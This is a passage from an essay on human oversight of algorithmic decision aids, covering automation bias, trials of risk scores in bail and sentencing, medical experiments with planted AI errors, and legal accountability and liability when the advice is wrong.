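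Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, or overlook a fire because no light did. Similarly, a radiologist might wrongly see a tumour where software has marked one, or miss one it has left unmarked. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This suggests that judges may defer heavily to risk scores, which they cannot verify at all on the day of sentencing.

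### Bail decisions in Dane County

Some of the best evidence from courts concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that American courts use soon after an arrest. It scores a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about criminal history, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that the scores do not use race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

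In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide whether to release people on a signature or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioners and the lawyers the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

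These changes had no detectable effect on any outcome the county cared about. Of the people in hearings with the PSA, 28% committed a new offence, compared with 27% in hearings without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to ask whether the PSA made the decisions themselves more accurate. This looks impossible, because nobody can see whether a person who had to post bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Randomisation solves the problem. Suppose there are two random groups of 1,000 people, and that in each group the same unknown number, N, would commit no crime if released on a signature. The commissioners release 750 people in each group, with these results:

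| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Unnecessary bail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 600 | 150 | N − 600 | N − 450 |
| With the score | 610 | 140 | N − 610 | N − 470 |

The score has prevented 20 mistakes, whatever N is. In the real data, the researchers found no significant difference in the rate of mistakes.

The commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases when they had not seen the PSA, and in about 75% when they had. When they disagreed with it, they were usually more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the commissioners imposed, and that a large language model would also have done worse than the commissioners.

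Whether the commissioners or the PSA made better decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the commissioners' own decisions were better if one unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as one release followed by violent crime. For releases followed by a missed court date, the threshold is 1.63. Someone who thinks a missed court date is worse than unnecessary bail therefore can't conclude from these data that the commissioners did better.

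The commissioners showed independence from the PSA, but the researchers found no clear sign that seeing its recommendations helped them override the mistaken ones. A commissioner who saw the score in half of her cases might have learned its patterns and applied them in the other half, which would make the effect of seeing it look smaller. The researchers assumed that this did not happen.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of benefit. The PSA distinguished poorly between higher-risk and lower-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of people there. If the other 95% would behave the same way with or without bail, even a perfect forecast would give a commissioner little room to improve outcomes.

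Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that risk scores in general estimate what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a judge needs to know what difference an intervention would make. Two defendants might have the same score because each has a 40% risk if released without bail. If bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's at 40%, it is useful only for the first.

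The same article analyses a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who did not see it released only 18% of people, and seeing it raised that to 24%. Whether this was an improvement again depends on how much harm is attributed to bail, since the case for showing judges the PSA was generally stronger when the researchers assumed that harm was greater.

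### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offences, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured how judges responded to the scores by comparing defendants just on either side of a cutoff, who are otherwise very similar. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all those with the lenient recommendation avoided jail or prison.

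The scores therefore changed who went to prison, but not how many nonviolent offenders did. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years.

The result was disappointing partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool rated young people as risky, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who departs from the score because he or she thinks a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence is not making an error of prediction, although a statistician who looked only at reoffending would call it underreliance.

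The discretion that let judges protect young defendants also allowed departures from the scores that are harder to defend. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high score.

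Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, although the policy had only authorised longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover, since they could share the blame if the offender committed another crime. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

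In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Legislators who want to reduce imprisonment without this effect would need to change the recommendations for young defendants, not just tell judges to follow them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that decision aids have had a modest effect or none on bail and sentencing decisions. Few of these judges seem to have followed the software blindly, but it hasn't clearly improved their decisions.

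### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments in medicine have found much stronger overreliance, partly because researchers can plant errors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

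| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison shows how much a wrong suggestion hurts, but not whether radiologists are better off without the system. Let a be the share of suggestions that are correct. An inexperienced reader's overall accuracy is then

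a × 79.7% + (1 − a) × 19.8%

If 70% of suggestions are correct, as in the last 40 cases, she is right 62% of the time. If 95% are correct, she is right 77% of the time. If she would be right 70% of the time unaided, at least 84% of the system's suggestions would have to be correct for it to help her. A hospital therefore needs to know both the system's error rate on the hospital's own patients and how its staff react to errors.

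A 2025 experiment found that experience can protect people who read brain scans from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. With so few readers, the result for the very experienced group may not hold elsewhere.

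*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025, in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model's advice on written cases. According to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*), they first had to complete training that included how to evaluate a model's output. Physicians who received only correct advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The others, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases, scored about 73%. If the whole gap came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 percentage points in each. Only 44 physicians took part, but it is troubling that their training did not prevent the lower scores.

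Wrong advice sometimes does less damage. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Overall, the feedback improved both groups' accuracy, even though the model was poor.

The people who benefit most from advice are often the least able to check it, as when junior doctors staffing a night clinic use a diagnostic system. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced physicians but not by specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

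Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial, on decisions about patient care, found a modest improvement from the same family of models.

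### Loss of skill

People who check a system's outputs need skills that they may lose by using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

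The drop is large, but the study was not a randomised trial. The centres may have examined different kinds of patients in the second period, or their doctors may have been busier. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention because they had got used to an alert, and that would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In either case, a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the system's misses should regularly measure how well they do without it.

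### When people and software do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Defenders of keeping a person in charge often expect the combination to outperform both. The combination's losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise.

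Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended heavily on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who know a subject well can probably tell better when to trust themselves, while people who are less accurate than the system tend to overrule it when it is right.

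This creates a problem for the law's preference for human decisions. Letting a person overrule software that is clearly better than she is may lower accuracy, and a court may have little reason to buy software that is worse. But most of these experiments compared average accuracy on one task. A person may still be useful if she catches rare disasters or knows facts the system lacks, as the emergency doctors treating patients with bleeding did.

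### Whether people defer more to software than to other people

Overreliance would be a reason to treat software more strictly than human experts only if people were better at resisting wrong advice from humans. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 265 doctors, who read chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the doctors that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. But wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever source they believed it came from.

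Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a similar result for government decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually careful.

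In other settings, people prefer algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave numerical advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

These experiments give the parity claim some support. A judge who copies a probation officer's mistaken opinion exercises no more judgment than one who copies a mistaken score, and courts should worry about both. But the experiments present a human expert's opinion in exactly the same form as software's. In practice, a judge can normally ask the officer how sure she is, and a hesitant answer may make the judge more cautious.

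Planning officers face the same risk when a tool such as PlanAssist drafts their reports. The English councils about to use it could ask officers to assess some applications without seeing the draft. They could also mix in a few old applications with an error planted in the draft, such as a missed protected tree, and count how many officers notice.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

Explanations often fail to help people reject bad advice, although they can show that the reasons for it are bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without help. An accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, or 4 when it came with a map of the image areas that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy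 by about 11 points, and the maps did not significantly reduce the harm, even though some highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

An explanation seems to help when it makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when it also drew its route, because they could see the line cross a wall. By contrast, a map of an X-ray can show a doctor that the software looked at the lower left lung, but she still has to decide whether there is pneumonia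 there.

Conversational models can set out a whole argument, which might be easier to check than a coloured map or only more persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that visible reasoning encourages people to treat a model as a thinking being, whose apparent expertise then gives them a reason to defer to it. It cites research in which people trusted a system more when it offered an explanation, even though the explanation was random. The article would therefore discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs at all.

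*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by contrast, reports an experiment in which doctors diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a bare answer, a list of possible diagnoses or no help. This is good evidence against a general ban on asking for reasons. But average accuracy can rise even if doctors do worse when the reasoning is fluent and wrong, and those are the cases that matter for oversight.

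Asking people to make their own decision before they see an algorithm's output may work better than explaining the output to them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that people overrelied on the advice less when they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it. Participants liked these versions least. A court could easily adopt the method by having judges write down a provisional sentence before opening the risk report. Comparing the provisional and final sentences would also show how much the risk score had changed the judge's decision.

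### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require a person to supervise an algorithm. He argues that people cannot do what these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still make it look as if someone is catching the errors, he argues, and so legitimise tools that governments should not be using. An agency can buy a flawed tool and point to the official supervising it, while the vendor says it only offered advice.

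Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve the tool before the agency adopted it.

The obvious reply is that imperfect supervision can still be better than none. If Dane County had followed the PSA automatically, more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. Many young people whom Virginia's judges kept out of prison would have gone there if the judges had followed the tool. Oversight also gives a defendant someone to talk to, which may matter to him even if it rarely changes the result. Requiring proof that oversight works could also leave a county with its existing judges, whose decisions nobody has ever tested.

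The reply is right that governments should not remove the person, but Green's argument does not depend on removing them. He objects to treating a person's presence as a substitute for testing the tool. He is convincing on this, since neither the training in Pakistan nor the mammography readers' experience was enough to neutralise wrong advice. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act may achieve little unless someone also measures what those people do. Testing the judges too would better answer the reply's last point.

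### Two legal tests of whether advice is only advice

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered when a credit score counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted the information, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

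The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the person is normally entitled to contest it and have a human review it. The court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection, in which the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it had no duty to do so.

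This is a good test because it depends on what people do with an output, not on who signs the letter, but it is hard to prove that a bank draws strongly on a score. The bank's decisions could match the score in 75% of cases even if the score had little influence. The Dane County commissioners agreed with the PSA about 75% of the time when they saw it and about 70% when they did not, so it had changed few decisions. A court would learn more by comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff, the method Stevenson and Doleac used. If the refusal rate jumps from 10% to 90% at the cutoff, the score determines most of the decisions there.

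The ruling would not have helped Eric Loomis even in Europe, because a separate directive covers police and criminal courts. It probably doesn't apply to AERIUS either, because AERIUS's figures describe a farm's emissions, not a person.

Under a 2016 US statute, software that supports a doctor's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets the doctor "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance is that the developer should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was built on and how well it did in testing, and should show the doctor the patient information it used. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does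 not qualify either, even if it explains its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed part of its guidance to let exempt software offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

The FDA's condition for the exemption, that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, suits a program that applies a published guideline, because she can check the guideline herself. It suits a neural network much less well, because she cannot learn from a description of the training data why the network made this recommendation for this patient. The condition also requires only that she be able to review the basis, not that she actually do so. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the whole mammogram, but when the suggestion was wrong, most of the ratings from the less experienced ones were wrong too. The FDA could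 address part of this problem by asking developers who claim the exemption to test typical users on cases with planted errors and publish how many errors the users caught.

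## Who answers when the advice is wrong

If people often miss a decision aid's errors, some of those errors will harm patients, defendants and permit applicants. Someone harmed by a human expert's bad advice can complain to a professional body or sue. When the bad advice comes from software, it is less clear who has to respond, because a company built the tool, a hospital or public body chose it, and a doctor or judge acted on it.

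### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official, a company or an agency, and the forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The relationship has four further elements:

- The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
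- The forum can ask questions.
- The forum can pass judgment.
- The actor may face consequences.

The consequences of being held accountable can be informal, such as bad publicity. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone can still be part of an accountability arrangement if parliament acts on the ombudsman's findings.

Accountability differs from causal responsibility. A nurse who misplaces a decimal point when entering a patient's blood test has caused a false sepsis alarm, but she may not have to explain herself to anyone. Liability, the legal duty to bear the cost of harm, is one possible consequence of being held accountable. It can also exist without the other elements of accountability, as when an insurer settles a claim and nobody finds out what went wrong. Transparency is not enough either. A vendor that publishes its validation study is accountable for it only if someone can question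 the study and act on the answers.

Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at what someone did, from approval or consultation beforehand. But people who expect to answer for a decision later have a reason to take more care when they make it.

### How human experts answer for their advice

In England, several forums can enforce expert witnesses' duties to the court, and the case of the paediatrician Roy Meadow shows how professional discipline works.

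In 1999 Meadow gave evidence against Sally Clark, who was on trial for murdering her two baby sons. He told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about one in 73 million. This was the square of one in 8,543, the estimated chance of a single cot death. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. If one cot death raised the chance of another to one in 100, the figure would be about one in 850,000. Both figures describe the chance of two cot deaths in such a family, which is different from the chance that Clark was innocent.

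The Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) describes what followed. The jury convicted Clark, and judges overturned the convictions in 2003 because the prosecution's pathologist had failed to disclose material evidence. They indicated that Meadow's evidence would probably have been enough to overturn them too. Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, and a panel struck Meadow off the register. A High Court judge reversed the panel's decision. He thought that experts who give honest evidence should not have to fear disciplinary complaints from people it upset, and that normally only a judge should be able to refer them to their regulator.

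The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected that immunity. According to the case digest *General Medical Council v Professor Sir Roy Meadow, Attorney General*, it reasoned that disciplinary proceedings exist to protect the public from unfit practitioners, not to punish past mistakes. Meadow still stayed on the register. Family Law's *Expert witness immunity from suit* reports that a majority found him guilty of some misconduct, but not serious professional misconduct, for misunderstanding the statistics and not pointing out that they were outside his expertise.

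Clients gained a second remedy in 2011, when the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Jones v Kaney* that they could sue their own expert witnesses for negligence. Witnesses had been immune from such claims for over 400 years. Jones had been hit by a car, and his lawyers hired Kaney, a clinical psychologist, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. The driver's expert thought Jones was exaggerating. According to Jones, Kaney then carelessly signed a joint statement that wrongly said she agreed he did not have the disorder and had found him deceitful. He settled for much less than he might have received and sued her.

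The UK Supreme Court abolished expert witnesses' immunity from being sued by their clients, by five votes to two. The main argument for keeping it was that experts who could be sued might hide opinions their clients would dislike. The majority replied that a careful expert can serve both client and court, and that barristers had continued to do their duty after losing a similar immunity in 2001. The two dissenting judges worried about worthless claims from disappointed litigants and would have left any change to Parliament.

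Montgomery (2011), in *Case Comment*, describes the ruling as covering at least claims by litigants against experts who owed them a duty. It would probably not have helped Clark sue Meadow, because he was the prosecution's witness. Eric Loomis would have had the same difficulty if a probation officer, rather than COMPAS, had wrongly rated him high risk.

Experts can also lose their reputation, and with it future work, but this sanction is unreliable. In 1995 the American Psychiatric Association expelled James Grigson, the psychiatrist who had claimed absolute certainty in Barefoot's case, but he went on testifying. Human experts are therefore less accountable in practice than the available sanctions suggest.

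### What is missing when software gives the advice

Some of Bovens's elements of accountability have a counterpart for software. In place of questioning, testers can change a system's inputs and see how its output changes. A court can judge whether the output was good enough, and a hospital can stop using the system. If the purpose of discipline is to protect the public, withdrawing a dangerous system does that as effectively as striking off a dangerous doctor.

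Software cannot have an obligation, and the prospect of being withdrawn from use does not make it more careful. A paediatrician who remembers what happened to Meadow has a reason to say when a question is outside her field, but a classifier has none, so its developer or the hospital has to set its limits.

It is also hard to identify the person who gave the opinion. Doctors labelled the training scans, engineers chose the model, a manager approved the threshold and a hospital committee bought the product. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He says a forum dealing with a large organisation can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for everyone, or judge each person by their own contribution. The last is the fairest, and medical tribunals use it, but someone has to reconstruct who did what. For a decision aid, it usually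 makes more sense to hold the company and the hospital to account as organisations, and the doctor for how she used the output.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. He held that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and influence it. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, but a learning system derives its behaviour from data and may keep changing in use, so in some cases neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be held responsible.

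When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the operator protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand. The people the Post Office prosecuted over Horizon's false shortfalls were in a similar position.

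Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a hospital could leave its doctors to answer for a diagnostic system's mistakes. The hospital buys a fast, accurate system, tells doctors to review its outputs instead of making full assessments, and gives each doctor more patients because reviewing takes less time. The doctors then approve nearly everything, but they are still the people patients sue. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for this role.

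The usual reply to Matthias is that developers, hospitals and doctors can share the necessary duties. A developer can't predict every output, but it can control how it tests the system, which uses it permits and how quickly it responds to reported errors. A hospital controls whether it checks the system on its own patients and how much time it gives its doctors. Each can fairly answer for what it controls. This reply is convincing about accountability, although it leaves some harm for which nobody deserves blame. That already happens in medicine, where a careful doctor who makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis is not negligent. The lack of blame becomes a serious problem when each party can truthfully say that another had the duty, which was the EU judges' concern in the SCHUFA case.

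### A missed tumour

Suppose a patient in England sees a hospital doctor about headaches and occasional double vision. The doctor orders a scan, an AI system reports no tumour, and the doctor sends the patient home. Eight months later another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and by then the patient has lost the sight in one eye.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English law would approach a claim against the doctor. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, courts have also required the practice to have a logical basis. Relying on a system that an authority such as NICE has recommended would normally count as reasonable, but it would be much harder to defend if the doctor used the system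 outside its intended scope or ignored symptoms that contradicted its advice, as double vision may have done here.

Berz uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand to clarify this kind of judgment, while noting that it is not part of English law. It calls a precaution reasonable if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a more detailed scan costs £300 and would prevent a loss worth £500,000 if there is a tumour. If the system's negative outputs are wrong for one in 5,000 patients who have only headaches, P × L is £100, which is less than the cost of the scan, so the doctor need not order it. If they are wrong for one in 500 patients who also have double vision, P × L is £1,000 and she should order the scan.

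A hospital can measure how often an opaque system errs for a particular type of patient without understanding the network. Berz objects that opacity prevents anyone from estimating the risk in an individual case, which is true if nobody has measured that error rate. The lack of local testing is therefore a bigger obstacle to estimating the risk than opacity is.

The patient would usually sue the hospital, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, such as by never testing the system on its own patients or by giving the doctor two minutes for each scan. Unlike a junior doctor, software is not an employee, so the hospital is not automatically liable for its mistakes. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan has proposed a statute that would change this.

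A claim against the developer would be harder. English law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so the patient need not prove carelessness, but it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product. A single missed tumour would also not be enough to prove a defect. If the developer had said that one negative output in 5,000 would be wrong, this could be that one. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

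The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the loss. If prompt treatment would have saved the sight of only 40% of such patients, the claim for the lost eye would normally fail, whether or not the doctor had used software.

Opacity makes negligence harder to prove because the patient may be unable to find out why the system missed the tumour. Courts sometimes infer negligence when an accident would not normally happen without it, but Berz points out that even well-tested systems make mistakes. A more promising argument is that the court should draw an inference against the hospital if it failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence about noise more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court drew no such inference from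 a missing telephone log because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

Record-keeping duties therefore matter. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. In this example, the second hospital found the tumour after eight months, by which time a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them. It would be better to store the output, the software version and the doctor's response with the patient's notes.

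The doctor could also have to explain herself to the GMC and might lose her licence, but no one at the developer holds a licence that could be taken away.

### When the doctor rejects correct advice

Suppose the system marked the tumour and the doctor dismissed the warning. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use diagnostic systems that clearly outperform them. A doctor who overruled such a system and turned out to be wrong would face a severe risk of liability. They feared that this would push doctors out of diagnosis. Future systems would learn from records that earlier systems had largely produced, and a repeated mistake might never be noticed. They therefore proposed that the legal standard of care should require meaningful human participation, and accepted that this would be expensive.

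Berz denies that a system's better average performance obliges doctors to follow it, partly because a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the one using it. She would first require regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and an output that the doctor can interpret in clinical terms. If all three conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice should have a reason based on evidence, such as a known weakness of the system in similar patients, rather than general unease.

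The third condition seems too strict for warnings. A doctor can order another test without believing that a mark on a scan is a tumour. If only one warning in 20 is right, P × L in the example is £25,000, far more than the £300 cost of the scan, whether or not she can tell why the system marked that spot. She should have a duty to investigate a warning from a well-tested system, even if she has no duty to accept its diagnosis. Being able to interpret the output matters more when acting on it is dangerous, as when a system recommends brain surgery.

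### How jurors judge these doctors

American juries decide many malpractice claims, so American doctors have reason to care what jurors think of AI. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes a 2021 experiment on this question by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, with a representative sample of 2,000 adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system suggested a standard or unusual dose of a chemotherapy drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the suggestion, and the patient came to harm.

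In an experiment, participants read stories about doctors who had received AI advice on a dose. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a standard dose than for rejecting it. When the suggested dose was unusual, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it, although many lawyers had assumed that refusing unusual advice was a doctor's safest legal course. The stories included no doctors without AI advice, so the experiment does not show whether doctors with AI are more likely to be liable than those without it.

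More recent experiments test how people judge radiologists who miss something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient. When they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third did. But if the AI had found the bleed, participants judged the radiologist more harshly, which the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, calls an "AI penalty". Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* likewise reports that participants were more likely to find a radiologist liable for disagreeing with the AI than for agreeing with it.

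Participants were being reasonable. If an accurate system also missed the bleed, the bleed may have been hard to see, and if the system found it, it was probably visible. But a warning is weaker evidence if the system often raises false alarms, so jurors also need to know how often it does.

The same researchers tested a change in procedure in 2026 with 282 participants. The participants judged a story in which an AI marked a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist called it normal, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had marked it (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). In the other, the radiologist read the scan once without the AI and again with its result. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was read once, compared with 53% when it was read twice.

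A first reading without the AI may also protect patients, since people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before seeing it. But a hospital could require two hurried readings mainly to impress jurors. The study cannot predict real verdicts, since jurors in a real trial would also hear experts and discuss the case with each other, and in England a judge would decide it alone. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

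Together, the experiments suggest that American doctors are usually safer agreeing with AI. That is a good incentive when the system is right more often than they are, but a bad one when a doctor has noticed something the system didn't have. She can reduce the risk of disagreeing by writing down what she noticed and why it matters before the outcome is known.

### Structures that could fill the gaps

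Several arrangements could supply the elements of accountability that software lacks. None supplies all of them.

| Structure | What it supplies | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who vouches for each output | An actor who must explain and whom a court can question | Time, or knowledge of how the system works |
| Licensing or approval before sale | A regulator's judgment, and a consequence if it can withdraw approval | Evidence about the setting where people use the system |
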